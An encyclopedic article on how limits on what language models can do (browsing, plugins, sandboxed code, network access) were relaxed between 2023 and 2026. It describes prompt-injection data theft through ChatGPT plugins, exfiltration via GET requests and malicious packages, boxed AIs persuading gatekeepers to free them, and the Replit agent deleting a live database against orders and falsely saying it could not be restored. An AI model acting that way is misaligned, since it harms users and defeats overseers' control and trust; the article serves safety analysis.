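# Erosion of affordance restrictions on language models, from chatbots to computer use (2023–2026)

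## The idea that limiting what an AI can do keeps it safe

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user supplies. By itself it can only produce text. To do anything else, such as open a web page, send an email or delete a file, it needs other software that a developer attaches to it. An affordance restriction limits what the model can do with that software, including which systems it can contact, what it can change there, what it can remember, and what it may do without a person's approval. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the chatbot could only return text. By late 2026, commercially available models could browse the web, run code, call outside services, remember their users and operate whole computers.

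One argument for restricting what an AI can do is that a system with no means of acting on the world cannot do catastrophic damage to it, however capable the system is and whatever its goals. The argument offers protection only if it is sound and someone keeps the restrictions in place.

### Affordances and the three pillars of agency

A group under the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave the argument a careful form in February 2025. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, define an AI's affordances as the extent of its possible actions, and so its capacity to create desired outcomes in the world. Their example is a person with locked-in syndrome, a near-total paralysis that leaves the mind intact. Such a person may be very intelligent but has zero affordances. (In practice many people with the syndrome can still blink or move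 their eyes, and some communicate that way, so even here "zero" is an idealisation.)

Affordances are one of three "pillars of agency" in the paper, which builds on work by the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark. The other two are intelligence, which is knowledge plus the memory and reasoning to use it, and goal-directedness, which is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a classifier that has only learned to match its data is not. A language model trained only on human text also lacks goals of its own, according to the paper, but developers typically give it some when they tune it to follow instructions and please human raters. Even an untuned model will behave as if it had a goal if the surrounding software writes one into its input.

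The central claim is that an AI system needs all three properties to pose the dangers of loss of control, the situation in which people can no longer correct a system or stop it. Removing any one of them would therefore be enough to mitigate "most categories of loss-of-control risk". Since each pillar comes in degrees, "all three" has to mean enough of all three. In notation that is not the group's own, let I, A and G stand for a system's intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, and I₀, A₀ and G₀ for the least amount of each that a catastrophe requires. Then:

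loss of control ⇒ (I ≥ I₀) and (A ≥ A₀) and (G ≥ G₀)

A system below any one of the three thresholds cannot cause a loss of control, though a system above all three might still do no harm. For affordances alone, this means that if A stays below A₀, there is no catastrophe, whatever the values of I and G.

Developers have clear reasons to prefer restricting an AI's affordances to limiting its intelligence or relying on its goals. Customers pay for intelligence, and Bengio and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals so that it avoids unwanted behaviour. Affordances look much easier to control, since they depend on network settings, file permissions and other things that engineers already know how to manage.

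The condition is weaker than it looks. Neither the paper nor the formula gives a value for A₀, and the threshold may fall as I rises, if a more capable model can do more with the same tools. The paper's claim also covers only "most" loss-of-control risk, and it does not cover misuse. Someone who asks a model how to design a bioweapon and then builds it supplies the goal and does the physical work. Bengio and colleagues treat that as a separate problem that calls for laws as well as filters on questions and answers.

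They also point out that even an AI in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain a program's effects, has some affordances because it interacts with its human operators. Internet access greatly widens its possible influence. The group argues that an AI confined to the internet could still do a lot, citing what human hackers have managed and the fact that the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

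### Boxes and oracles

The worry about operators is older than language models. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of superhuman AI, considered a proposal to keep such a system on sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers, until it convinced them that it was safe. Yudkowsky thought that an AI well beyond human ability would talk its keepers into releasing it. He offered to play the AI in a game, the AI-box experiment, with people who could not imagine being persuaded.

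In the AI-box experiment, one player acts as an AI and the other as a gatekeeper, and they talk in a private chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI, and may refuse for any reason or none. Yudkowsky wrote down the rules after the first two games, but reports that he had already followed the ones for the AI player. They forbid the AI player to offer real money or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and voluntarily, without being tricked. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July, and promised them $10 and $20 respectively if they did not release him. According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, he won both games and then lost two of three later ones.

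Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. There were only five games, a human played the AI, and the players never disclosed what they had typed. The wins do show that a gatekeeper's confidence beforehand is a poor guide to what they will do. But they can't be used to estimate how often people yield, and the losses show that some people hold out, at least against Yudkowsky.

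A decade later, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined a narrower version of the same proposal, an "Oracle AI" that acts in the world only by answering questions. The paper considered this design because the general problem of making a superintelligent system safe had proved harder than expected, but it found considerable challenges even here. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) described one of these challenges. Most oracles would have a motive to increase their own power, and could try to do so by wording their answers to steer the people who read them.

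That objection applies only if the oracle has preferences about the world. Without them, it has no reason to manipulate anybody, although its answers may still change things, since a published election forecast can shift the vote. This helps explain the design that Bengio and colleagues propose, the "Scientist AI", which only estimates how probable an answer is. They try to eliminate its goal-directedness and also limit its affordances to computing those estimates. By their own argument, either measure alone should be enough. They adopt both because safety protocols need redundancy, especially when goal-directedness comes in degrees.

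### How text becomes action

In a chatbot without tools, a program sends the conversation so far to the model, the model generates a continuation piece by piece, and the program displays it. If the model writes "I have booked your table", the program displays the sentence without booking a table. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, which announced ChatGPT's first tools in March 2023, says that an unaided language model can only "emit text", and that another process is needed to follow any instructions in that text.

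That other process is the scaffold, ordinary software around the model that turns its text into actions. A tool is any function outside the model that the scaffold lets it call. One tool call goes like this:

1. A developer describes the tool in writing. OpenAI's sample was a to-do list manager, with a name, a one-line description for the model to read, and a link to a specification of the requests that the service accepts.
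2. The scaffold places this description in the model's context, the text that the model processes before it replies.
3. When a user's request seems to need the tool, the model writes a call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that gives the tool's name and the inputs (here, perhaps, "add" and "buy milk").
4. The scaffold recognises the call and sends the corresponding request to the service.
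5. The scaffold adds the result to the context as more text, and the model carries on, either with an answer for the user or with another call.

An agent is a model that repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has finished a task. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new plugins will deliver real-time stats* (2023) quoted the OpenAI team describing the model's role in this as "an intelligent API caller". An API is an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

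A model has very little information about the tools it calls. In *Build a New Plugin in under a Minute…*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram made up the term "geo influence disk", wrote a tool to draw one on a map, and asked ChatGPT for one. ChatGPT called the tool and correctly inferred what the term meant. It had only the function's name and the question to go on, because it could not read the code or see the picture. Another of Wolfram's example tools sent a text message to the person who had set it up. The model receives both tools as a name and some inputs, but the second is an action tool, meaning that it changes something outside the conversation.

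Because the scaffold carries out all of a model's actions, a developer can widen or narrow the model's affordances without retraining it, and so can anyone else who can send it text and run software on its replies. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could do this with their own design, the Scientist AI, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next to pursue a goal, carrying out each answer through external scaffolding, and feeding the new observations back in. The question-answering system would then be part of an agent, even though its developer had given it no tools.

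### ChatGPT in November 2022

*ChatGPT is OpenAI’s latest fix for GPT-3* (MIT Technology Review, 30 November 2022) described ChatGPT as a demo, a spin-off of the earlier model GPT-3 that answered questions in back-and-forth dialogue. OpenAI (2022) called it a research preview in its launch post and made it free to use. OpenAI had tuned a model from its GPT-3.5 series using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People ranked alternative replies, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and OpenAI then trained the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scored highly.

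In its launch post, OpenAI listed ChatGPT's known faults. The chatbot sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, changed its answers when a question was slightly rephrased, was wordy, guessed at the meaning of unclear questions instead of asking, and sometimes complied with harmful requests. These faults all concerned the text it produced, as did the safeguards, which were training to refuse inappropriate requests and an automatic filter for some kinds of unsafe content. The post did not mention tools, browsing or memory between conversations. An early OpenAI help page, *What is ChatGPT*, did say that the chatbot was "not connected to the internet" and knew little of events after 2021, but it gave these limits as reasons for users to check whether the answers were true.

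ChatGPT thus looked like an oracle at launch, but OpenAI did not present its missing connections as containment. Four months later, in the plugins announcement, the company described language models without tools as "still limited" and presented tools as the remedy. The November 2022 baseline therefore only describes the product as it launched, and OpenAI broke no promise by departing from it. ChatGPT's first restrictions in the stricter sense, limits that OpenAI chose and gave safety reasons for, arrived with its first tools.

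OpenAI trained ChatGPT with human feedback, which Bengio and colleagues describe as one of the methods developers typically use to give a language model goals. It is therefore hard to attribute the 2022 product's safety to a lack of goal-directedness. Its modest abilities helped keep it safe, as did the fact that it could reach only the person typing.

### Five kinds of restriction

Developers have restricted affordances in five main ways, and the plugins of March 2023 already showed all of them.

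| Kind of restriction | What it settles | Example from ChatGPT's first plugins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | Which systems the model can contact | Code that the model wrote ran without internet access |
| Reading or writing | Whether the model can change what it reaches | The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms |
| Narrow or general tools | Whether a tool does one job or opens a whole environment | A restaurant-booking service did one job; a Python interpreter could run any program within its sandbox |
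| Persistence | What outlasts the conversation | The interpreter's disk space was temporary |
| Human approval | What needs a person's consent | OpenAI tied actions on a user's behalf to the user's explicit request |

Developers can limit a model's web access without removing it entirely. OpenAI's *Offline web search in ChatGPT*, a later help page, describes a search mode that can retrieve only pages already in OpenAI's index or cache, not the live web.

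An AI that is only allowed to read web pages can still send information out. OpenAI limited its first browser to GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages, and acknowledged that this "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain risks. A GET request can carry information in the address it requests. Yudkowsky recognized this problem in 2002, when his rules for the AI-box game listed an "input-only" internet connection that can send arbitrary GET requests among the things a real AI could obviously use to escape.

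The kinds of restriction also interact. A general-purpose tool such as a browser or a command line can replace many narrow ones, so a careful list of permitted services restricts little if the model also has an unrestricted browser. OpenAI's Python interpreter was also a very general tool, but OpenAI put very tight limits on its reach. Unlike the other four kinds, approval leaves the system able to act but makes the action wait for a person, so its value depends on how carefully that person reviews it.

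### What it would mean to hold affordances fixed

The strictest reading is that, after some starting date, no deployed model gets a wider setting on any of the five kinds of restriction. This is stricter than the affordance condition, which allows any amount of widening below A₀. But a developer who wants to use that room has to know roughly where A₀ lies, and no one has measured it. Without a measurement, we can only check whether developers kept the limits they had stated, and what they replaced the dropped ones with.

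Changes that replace one restriction with another are hard to score. Suppose a developer opens a sealed sandbox to the internet and adds a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. The agent now has wider reach but is subject to tighter approval. These two changes have no common scale, so the system's total affordances may end up lower, higher or about the same. The developer's belief that the new safeguard makes up for the old one needs its own evidence.

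The condition A(s, t) < A₀, where A(s, t) denotes the affordances of system s at time t, also has to hold for every deployed system at all times, because limiting affordances offers no protection against a single system that has reached A₀. A cautious company can keep its own products below A₀, but it can't do the same for a competitor's products or for the scaffold that a stranger builds around a model whose text anyone can buy.

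## Web browsing and ChatGPT plugins, 2021–2024

OpenAI connected a language model to the web almost a year before it released ChatGPT. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) described a version of GPT-3 that looked for evidence on live web pages before answering a question. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

The software around the model gave it a written summary of its situation, including the question and the text of the current page near the cursor. The model replied with one of ten commands. It could search Microsoft Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll up or down, return to the top, go back a page, quote a passage as evidence, or stop, either to write its answer or to skip the question. The software ignored any other output. After each command, it started the model again with an updated summary, which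 was the model's only memory of its earlier steps.

The model learned to use the browser from about 6,000 human demonstrations. Its best version wrote 64 answers to each question, a second model trained on human preferences ranked them, and the highest-ranked answer was kept. Human judges preferred those answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

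Nakano and colleagues also considered the risks of live web access. A model that could fill in forms could edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit as a reliable-looking source. Even if no human demonstrated this, a model that happened to do it during training would probably learn to repeat it, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score.

The WebGPT paper judged the risk from the model itself to be "very low" for two reasons. The model could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, so it had no direct way to edit anything. It also seemed far from capable enough to find a way around its restrictions, though the paper said a more capable system might. The paper's only citation for this kind of escape was Max Harms's science fiction novel *Crystal Society*. The paper concluded that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should rise with the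 model's capabilities, even during training, and suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early.

This is the affordance condition with a qualification, that a restriction strong enough for one model may be too weak for its successor. Nakano and colleagues concentrated on what a model might do to the web, but web pages can also affect a model. In a prompt injection attack, instructions hidden in content that a model reads cause it to act against its user's wishes. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to agents, later judged from WebGPT's design that it was easy to hijack, because it did not clean the text it took from websites and had no other defence. A hijacked WebGPT could have done little beyond running odd searches and giving a bad answer, but the same weakness matters much more in a system that can also read its user's email.

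### How a plugin worked

OpenAI gave ChatGPT its first tools on 23 March 2023. It hosted two of them, a web browser and a code interpreter, and published the code for a third, which searched a user's or organisation's documents. Twelve companies supplied the first third-party plugins, including Expedia, Instacart, OpenTable, Slack and Zapier.

A company that already ran an online service could build a ChatGPT plugin with little new software. It needed an API, which could be an existing one, and a specification of that API in OpenAPI, a standard format for listing the requests a service accepts and the inputs each one takes. It also needed a manifest, a short file that linked to the specification and described the plugin for ChatGPT. The manifest for OpenAI's sample to-do list plugin contains one name and description for users and another pair for the model, the type of login required (in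 this case none), a logo, a link to legal information and a contact email.

Users chose which plugins to turn on when they started a conversation, and the documentation for those plugins entered the model's context. According to a guide from MIT Sloan, users could turn on up to three plugins per session, and ChatGPT chose which of them, if any, to use for a given request.

The plugin design made it very easy to add a tool, because the model only had to read a page of documentation. But it also put text from strangers in the same context as the user's instructions. Some of this text came from the plugin's developer, and some from whatever the plugin retrieved, such as a web page or an email that anyone could have written.

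### What the browser could and could not do

OpenAI restricted its own browser to GET requests. Every request a browser sends to a website uses a method, most commonly GET or POST. GET retrieves whatever is at a given address, while POST delivers data for the site to act on, such as an order, a comment or a new password. When someone fills in a checkout page and presses "buy", the browser normally sends a POST request, so a browser limited to GET can read a shop's pages but normally can't place an order.

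Websites are supposed to take no action in response to a GET request beyond returning the page, but this is a convention that the browser cannot enforce. Most sites follow it, which is why search engines can visit millions of links without buying anything. Some sites do not, such as those with "unsubscribe" links that take effect as soon as the page loads.

OpenAI said it wanted to keep the browser useful for finding information while excluding "transactional" operations such as form submission, which create more opportunities for security and safety problems. WebGPT's limit had been nominally stricter, because that model could only follow links it found, whereas a GET-only rule does not by itself restrict which addresses a model may request.

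Several other restrictions applied to the browser:

- It ran in an isolated service, separate from the rest of OpenAI's infrastructure.
- It searched through Bing, whose "safe mode" filtered out some problematic content.
- It identified itself to websites as "ChatGPT-User" and obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone.
- It limited how often it contacted a site.
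- It showed users which sites it had visited and cited them in its answers.

Most of these measures protected someone other than the general public. Isolation protected OpenAI, while robots.txt and the traffic limit protected website owners, who had reason to worry that people would read ChatGPT's answer and never visit their sites.

ChatGPT gained third-party plugins for taking actions on the same day as its read-only browser, but none of the browser's limits applied to them. OpenAI said that plugins would let models perform "safe, constrained actions" at a user's explicit request, and called them a "safety-first" way to connect models to the outside world. The main constraint was the API behind each plugin, since ChatGPT could make only the requests that the service accepted. That limit was tight for a restaurant-booking service but much looser for Zapier, which links applications to each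 other. Zapier's single plugin gave ChatGPT access to Gmail, Google Sheets, Trello and many other services.

### OpenAI's reasons and its red-team findings

OpenAI said it introduced plugins mainly to meet demand. Users had asked for them since ChatGPT launched, and outside developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins are publishers' worst nightmare* quotes Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, calling plugins "a heavily requested feature" but "very experimental still". OpenAI also argued that tools would improve answers. A browser would let a model report recent events, and citations would make its answers easier to check, which might reduce both invented facts and users' overreliance on the model. The company also expected models with tools to have a much larger economic impact than models without them.

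OpenAI mentioned the developers' experiments only as evidence of interest, not as an argument that withholding plugins would achieve little when outsiders could attach tools to a model themselves.

Before the launch, OpenAI staff and outside collaborators tested plugins by trying to misuse them (red-teaming). They found that plugins without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions, and misuse information that ChatGPT sent to them. OpenAI said it was using these findings to restrict risky behaviour and to show users when a plugin was operating. The findings also informed its decision to release plugins gradually, starting with a small group of developers and subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version.

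This was more evidence than Nakano and colleagues had offered for WebGPT, which fits their view that the burden of proof should grow. But OpenAI did not say how often the attacks had succeeded or how well the new safeguards stopped them. OpenAI had released GPT-4 nine days earlier, and it no longer argued that the model was too weak to be dangerous. It now based its reassurance on the safeguards and the slow rollout.

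### Wider release and the withdrawal of browsing

The slow rollout took seven weeks. On 12 May 2023, OpenAI began giving all Plus subscribers browsing and third-party plugins as beta features they could switch on in their settings, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. By then there were more than 70 third-party plugins, according to an OpenAI post reproduced in Digital Trends' *These 2 new ChatGPT features are about to change everything*. Later that month, Microsoft announced that the same plugins would work with Bing Chat and its Windows assistant, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Plus is getting a massive upgrade* reported.

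Within a week of the beta, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the kind of attack that the red-teamers had predicted. He had ChatGPT read a web page through a third-party plugin called WebPilot. Instructions hidden on the page led ChatGPT to fetch his latest email through the Zapier plugin and then send a summary of it out through WebPilot as part of a web address. The software developer Simon Willison (2023), who described the demonstration on 19 May, called it the first working example he had seen of prompt injection stealing private data through ChatGPT plugins.

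This was one demonstration by a researcher who withheld the text of the attack. Still, it shows that the released product's safeguards could fail against a problem OpenAI already knew about. The theft combined WebPilot's ability to read web pages with Zapier's ability to read email. Neither tool had to change anything, so a rule that allowed reading and forbade writing would not have prevented it.

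On 3 July 2023 OpenAI disabled ChatGPT's own browser because some users had discovered that ChatGPT would print the full text of paywalled articles on request. MediaPost's *OpenAI Disables Browse with Bing Beta Over Paywall Issue* quoted the company as saying it acted "out of an abundance of caution" and to "do right by content owners". The browser obeyed robots.txt, but this had not prevented the problem, presumably because many publishers let automated visitors read whole articles so that search engines can index them. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Shut Down Browse With Bing After Accessing Paywalled Content* cited a post in which the head of Bing said that Bing Chat already had a mechanism to keep paywalled text out of its answers, provided that the publisher had marked the page.

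OpenAI restored the browser for Plus subscribers on 27 September, after twelve weeks off, and took it out of beta on 17 October. In its note on the return, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would give direct links to sources and was no longer limited to data from before September 2021, but did not mention paywalls or say what had changed.

The episode shows that a company can withdraw a widely used tool at short notice. It is weaker evidence of whether a company would do so to prevent a catastrophe, since the complaint came from publishers, concerned one specific behaviour, and had a likely technical remedy. The withdrawal was also narrow. OpenAI's notes record no pause for third-party plugins, although some, such as WebPilot, could also fetch web pages.

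### From plugins to GPTs

Third-party plugins never became popular. By early June 2023 Altman had said in an interview that they did not yet have "product-market fit", meaning that too few people wanted them as they stood. The interviewers soon took the article down at OpenAI's request, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs*. Willison used the browser and the code interpreter every day, but had not made a habit of using any third-party plugin. He cited the writer Matt Rickard's explanation that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on the company's website, while people who don't know find it hard to steer a plugin towards it through conversation.

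On 6 November 2023, OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone with a Plus or Enterprise subscription could build. The builder gives a GPT instructions, reference material and a selection of tools. These can include custom actions, which connect the GPT to an outside service through that service's API, as plugins did. That December, OpenAI emailed plugin developers to say that much of the setup was similar and to invite them to move their work to GPTs.

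Many of the developers were unhappy, and Gizmodo reported complaints that plugins could do more than GPTs. By March 2024, OpenAI claimed that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins, in a statement quoted in Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*. OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March and let existing ones continue until 9 April. By its count, the plugin store had a little over 1,000 plugins, while the GPT Store, opened in January, already had hundreds of thousands of GPTs.

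Gizmodo suggested that OpenAI may have retired plugins partly for security reasons. Researchers had told *Wired* that plugins could expose a user's chat history and personal information, and could let an attacker run code on the user's machine. OpenAI cited the popularity of GPTs and improvements that plugin users had requested. If GPTs matched plugins' features, as OpenAI claimed, retiring plugins did not reduce what ChatGPT could do through outside services.

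Weak take-up therefore led OpenAI to end the plugins product, but ChatGPT kept its access to tools. The tools Willison found useful were OpenAI's own, and they survived. Connections to outside services also survived, because users had been disappointed by having to pick plugins from a store and steer them by chat, and OpenAI could change that while keeping the underlying API calls.

OpenAI has repackaged those connections several times since. In December 2025 it invited developers to submit "apps" that could, among other things, order groceries (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). In July 2026 it replaced its App Directory with a Plugin Directory, reviving the name "plugin". OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes the new plugins as bundles of instructions and connected apps. The apps can both read and write, subject to permissions and approval settings. OpenAI's *Managing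 GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for GPTs and directs their creators to plugins.

### Which limits had gone by 2024

OpenAI had removed most of the limits on who could connect ChatGPT to an outside service by the time it closed the plugin store. In March 2023 users had to join a waitlist, and OpenAI invited developers individually. A year later anyone who paid $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus could browse the web with ChatGPT and build a GPT that called a service of their choice.

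The limit on form submission seems to have lasted longer, since OpenAI's release notes up to April 2024 do not announce any change to it. But the limit covered only OpenAI's browser. From the first day, a user who wanted ChatGPT to place an order could use a plugin instead, and later a GPT with a suitable action, so OpenAI did not have to lift the limit to let ChatGPT take such actions.

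## Code execution, from a sealed sandbox to networked coding agents

OpenAI's other in-house plugin of March 2023, the code interpreter, was more restricted than the browser. ChatGPT could write a Python program, run it, read the output and try again, but the program could not contact the internet. OpenAI ran the code behind a firewall and capped the computing resources of each session. A session lasted at most one chat, and later programs in the same session could build on earlier ones. Users could upload files to work on and download the results.

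OpenAI worried mainly that code written by a model might have "unintended side-effects in the real world". The company acknowledged that blocking network access made the tool less useful, but called this "the right initial tradeoff". The block probably made little difference at first. In early user studies, OpenAI found the tool especially useful for mathematics, data analysis and converting files between formats, tasks that usually don't need a connection once the user has uploaded the data.

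On 6 July 2023 OpenAI began giving the code interpreter to all Plus subscribers, as a beta feature that they had to turn on. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thought it might be the most useful AI application so far, according to *Wharton professor says ‘things that took me weeks to master in my PhD’ take ‘seconds’* (Pastis, 2023). The interpreter still had no internet access in September 2025, when *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter* (Willison, 2025) compared it with the one Anthropic had released for Claude. By then both companies had released other products that ran code with fewer limits.

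### What a sandbox and a network block each prevent

A program written by a language model could delete every file it can find and send copies to a stranger, either because the model made a mistake or because someone planted instructions in a file the model read. A sandbox that restricts file access limits the damage to the files inside it. Blocking network access stops the program from sending the copies out, wiping a remote database, flooding a website with requests or downloading malware.

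The file and network restrictions depend on each other, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. Without a network restriction, a hijacked agent could send out sensitive files such as SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers). Without a file restriction, it could easily break out of the sandbox and gain network access.

Neither restriction covers the code the agent hands back. If the agent writes a program with a security hole, or an attacker's instructions lead it to insert one, the program leaves the sandbox as soon as the user accepts the work.

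### Claude Code on the user's own machine

Anthropic released Claude Code on 24 February 2025 as a "limited research preview". Developers ran it from their terminal, the text window where they type commands. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), it could search and read code, edit files, run tests, use command-line tools and send finished changes to GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Anthropic, whose own staff already found the tool indispensable, wanted to learn how developers used Claude for coding in order to improve later models.

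The code interpreter ran on a temporary computer that contained only what the user had uploaded. Claude Code ran on the developer's own computer, which held the project, its testing tools, and everything else the developer kept there. The main safeguard was that Claude Code asked for the user's consent before it changed a file or ran most commands.

In February 2025, Claude Code gave a commercial model the use of its customers' command lines. Anthropic did not have to lift a restriction to allow this, because Claude Code was a new product that had never had the code interpreter's isolation, and OpenAI's tradeoff had never applied to Anthropic. Someone who checked only whether each company had kept its stated limits would therefore have missed the change.

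Anthropic added an optional sandbox for those commands on 20 October 2025. It had found that constant requests for approval slowed developers down and could lead them to approve things without reading them. Inside the sandbox, commands could change files only in the project's directory and contact only approved websites, so Claude could run them without asking. Anthropic reported that this cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use, though that figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

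### Codex goes online

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, launched on 16 May 2025 with a design much closer to the code interpreter's. It ran in OpenAI's cloud, where each task had its own container, an isolated environment holding a copy of the user's project. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the container had internet access while it fetched the project and installed the third-party packages the project needed, but OpenAI cut the connection before the model took control. When the model finished, the user could inspect every changed line and a log of the model's commands before accepting the changes.

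OpenAI identified four risks specific to Codex: users might ask it for malware, an attacker might hijack it by prompt injection, it might make mistakes, or it might claim to have finished work it hadn't done. OpenAI listed the network block as a mitigation for the first three, and considered it "a critical layer of defense" if an injection succeeded. OpenAI had also trained the model to ignore injected instructions, which the model did in 98% of tests. But the sample attacks OpenAI described were mild, such as telling the model to abandon its task or print "HACKED!", so the figure is a poor guide to how the model would fare against someone trying to steal a company's code.

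Eighteen days later, on 3 June, OpenAI let users give Codex internet access. Access remained off by default, and in a post quoted in Willison's *Codex agent internet access* (2025), Altman said that there were "complex tradeoffs" and that people should read about the risks carefully. OpenAI added the option so that Codex could install dependencies, upgrade packages and run tests that rely on outside services, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Maginative's *OpenAI's Codex Gets a Major Upgrade* says developers had been asking for this since the launch. OpenAI also gave Plus subscribers access to Codex that day, including the internet option.

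Unlike the launch of Claude Code, this change relaxed a company's own safety limit in an existing product. OpenAI replaced a block on internet access for everybody with settings that each user could choose. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three starting points for the list of permitted websites: an empty list, a preset of sites that programmers commonly download packages from, or the whole internet. Users can also restrict Codex to GET and two similar methods for retrieving information. OpenAI warns users about prompt injection, theft of code or passwords, malware, and code whose licence restricts its use, and tells them to review the agent's output and work log.

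### A task with a missing package

Suppose a user asks Codex to make a Python program save its results as an Excel spreadsheet. The model writes code that uses openpyxl, a free package for handling Excel files, and runs the program's tests. The tests fail because the package isn't in the container. The model then runs the usual command to download it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of Python code, but this also fails because the network is off.

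Early users ran into this problem. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one person complained that none of their JavaScript or TypeScript projects had worked in Codex. Another replied that all dependencies had to go in the setup script, a list of commands the user writes in advance. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, this works because Codex copies the project into the container and runs the setup script with internet access before applying the restriction on the agent. But here the model chose openpyxl partway through the task, so the user would have to add it to the script and start again.

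Turning on internet access with the preset list solves the problem because the list includes PyPI. The model downloads openpyxl, reruns the tests and carries on.

The user has now accepted new risks. Anyone can publish a package on PyPI, so if the model misspells a package's name, it may install one that an attacker has published under that misspelling. The package's code can then do whatever the container allows. Its documentation may also contain hidden instructions for the model. An offline agent could already encounter such instructions in a package installed by the setup script, but it could not send anything out.

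OpenAI's documentation illustrates the danger with a GitHub bug report containing a request to run a short script that supposedly causes an error. When Codex runs it, the script sends the project's most recent change to an outside server. Either the preset list or the restriction on methods would stop this attack, since the list doesn't include that server and the script uses POST. But Willison counted 71 domains on the preset list and thought any of them might offer a way to leak data, though he considered OpenAI's overall approach sensible.

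Even if the agent is kept offline, a malicious package could steal the project's code during setup. The setup script runs with full internet access after the project is already in the container, so the package could copy the code and send it out before the network block takes effect and the model starts work.

### Claude's file-creation tool

Anthropic chose a middle setting when it gave Claude a similar environment on 9 September 2025. An earlier feature had run JavaScript in the user's browser, while the new one gave Claude a container on a server, where it could run programs to produce spreadsheets, slide decks and other documents. Anthropic introduced it in *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) as a preview for some paid plans, and users had to turn it on. At the end of the announcement, Anthropic warned that the feature gave Claude internet access that "may put your data at risk"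 and told users to monitor their chats closely.

On the first day, Willison found that Claude's programs could not fetch data from two ordinary websites but could install a package from PyPI. The container's outgoing traffic went through a proxy server that allowed connections only to Anthropic, GitHub and a few package libraries. This access made the tool more capable than ChatGPT's code interpreter, which could not install additional packages, but it also made data easier to steal. Willison suspected that GitHub alone offered an enormous number of ways to get data out. He thought Anthropic was unfairly passing the problem to users by telling them to watch for trouble, though he wasn't sure what more the company could do.

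In October 2025 Anthropic made the feature generally available on paid plans and added controls over network access. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* records that by November 2026 the feature was also available on free accounts and turned on by default. Individual users also got default network access to approved package sources, which had grown to include libraries for the Rust programming language and the Ubuntu operating system. The feature had started about fourteen months earlier as an experiment for people who had seen a warning.

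Anthropic still acknowledges that hidden instructions could trick Claude into sending private information to an attacker. It lists several defences, including a classifier that looks for such instructions and stops the work if it finds any. Organisations can also choose among four levels of network access: none, package libraries only, package libraries plus chosen websites, or nearly the whole internet.

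Even the first setting controls only the container, and Claude can have other tools outside it. Anthropic says that the setting removes the risk of data leaving the sandbox "entirely", but adds in a note that connections through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI applications to outside tools, still work.

### The Replit database

The best-known coding-agent accident of 2025 happened on Replit, a website where people build and run software with an AI agent's help. That July, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software company founders, reported on X that Replit's agent had deleted the live database his application was using, even though he had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

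Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, so that an agent could experiment without touching live data. The company also promised easier restoration from backups and a mode that let users plan with the agent while preventing it from changing their code.

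Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction, so the agent could still make them. Replit responded by restricting what the agent could reach. Two months earlier, OpenAI had warned that Codex, if given network access, could accidentally destroy data in a remote database. One case can't show how often agents do this, and Lemkin recovered his data, but it does show that a coding agent with access to something valuable can cause serious damage even without an attacker or unusual ability.

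### Default settings in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic use different defaults. The table draws on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and other documentation from both companies, and it lists each setting as of the latest date for which it is clear.

| Product | As of | Default for commands that the model runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex in the cloud | May 2026 | No internet access after setup |
| Codex on the user's machine | May 2026 | No internet access; a sandbox typically limits it to the current project |
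| Claude Code on the user's machine | October 2026 | No sandbox; permission rules apply |
| Claude Code in the cloud | July 2026 | Internet access to a list of approved domains |
| Claude's file creation, individual plans | November 2026 | Internet access to approved package sources |
| Claude's file creation, new Enterprise customers | November 2026 | No internet access |

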